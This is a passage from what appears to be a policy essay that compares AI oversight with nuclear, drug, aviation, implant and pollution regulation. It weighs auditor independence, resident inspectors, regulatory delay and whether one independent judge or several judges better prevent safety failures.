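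An auditor also needs longer to learn how an AI developer works than to sample a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn a client's business. Nuclear power is a better model for constant observation. The NRC stationed two resident inspectors at every plant after Three Mile Island. They were much like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, except that the power companies could not refuse them.

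Nuclear regulation is also the closest match in that regulators had to judge the risk of disasters that had hardly ever happened. In 1975 an official study estimated the chances of reactor accidents, and its summary concluded that they were less likely and less serious than fires or air crashes. The NRC later withdrew its approval of that summary. Longstreth and colleagues say later analysis found that the study had correctly identified the type of failure behind Three Mile Island. A study can therefore help find weak points even when people dispute its overall risk estimate.

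Regulators in older industries had more time than AI regulators do. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to create a new licensing route for advanced reactors, and the agency finished it in March 2026. An AI rule that took seven years would describe models no longer in use. Slower change also gave regulators time to train staff, although the advice to Congress in the 1950s shows that even the nuclear regulator could not do so at first. AI regulators need trained staff now, and most people with the right skills work for developers.

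Mengesha adds that the older systems learned from their failures and built trust over decades. In AI, harm may be too fast and severe for learning from failures to be acceptable. The harms also fit less neatly into categories. For example, a cyberattack could disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures. Regulators can also be slow to learn even from an obvious failure. After one 737 MAX crash and a forecast of 15 more, the FAA still waited.

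### A lone judge and a dependent judge

We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whether a more independent judge would have prevented each failure, and whether a second judge would have.

| | A judge with no stake in the result | A second judge with power to act |
|---|---|---|
| **AEC and Fermi 1** | Probably, since the commissioners wanted the programme to succeed | Probably, if Michigan could have blocked the permit |
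| **Slow drug approval** | No, since the FDA had no stake in the drugs' sales | Only if either judge could approve a drug alone |
| **737 MAX** | Probably, if the FAA's managers had also resisted Boeing | Probably, if foreign regulators had examined MCAS themselves |
| **PIP implants** | Only with surprise visits or product tests | Yes, and sooner if the French regulator had inspected earlier |
| **Gujarat audits** | Yes, as part of the package | Yes, since the repeated readings helped to keep auditors honest |

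Safety findings are falsified or suppressed mainly because of who pays, appoints or instructs the judge. This happened under a single national authority, the AEC, and among several dozen competing audit firms in Gujarat. A second auditor would have done little for a factory's neighbours if the factory had chosen that auditor too. A final judge without a stake in the industry can do better than many judges who depend on it, as Kelsey did with thalidomide.

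Having only one judge causes a different problem, because no one else can correct its mistakes. In May 1969 Minnesota told a nuclear plant under construction to release no more than about 3% of the radioactivity the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed. The limit was practical, since most plants' releases were already below that level. But federal courts ruled that only the AEC could regulate radiation from nuclear plants. In 1971 the AEC itself proposed much lower limits. Minnesota may have been no wiser than the AEC, but the ruling meant a state with a reasonable objection had to wait for the AEC to change its mind.

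Delay does not clearly belong to either group. It comes partly from understaffing, as at the AEC, and partly from officials' greater fear of visible harm. Several agencies that each had a veto would share that fear, and a company would have to wait for the slowest of them. If any one of them could approve a product, the wait would be shorter, but thalidomide would have reached American pharmacies as soon as the most trusting agency approved it.
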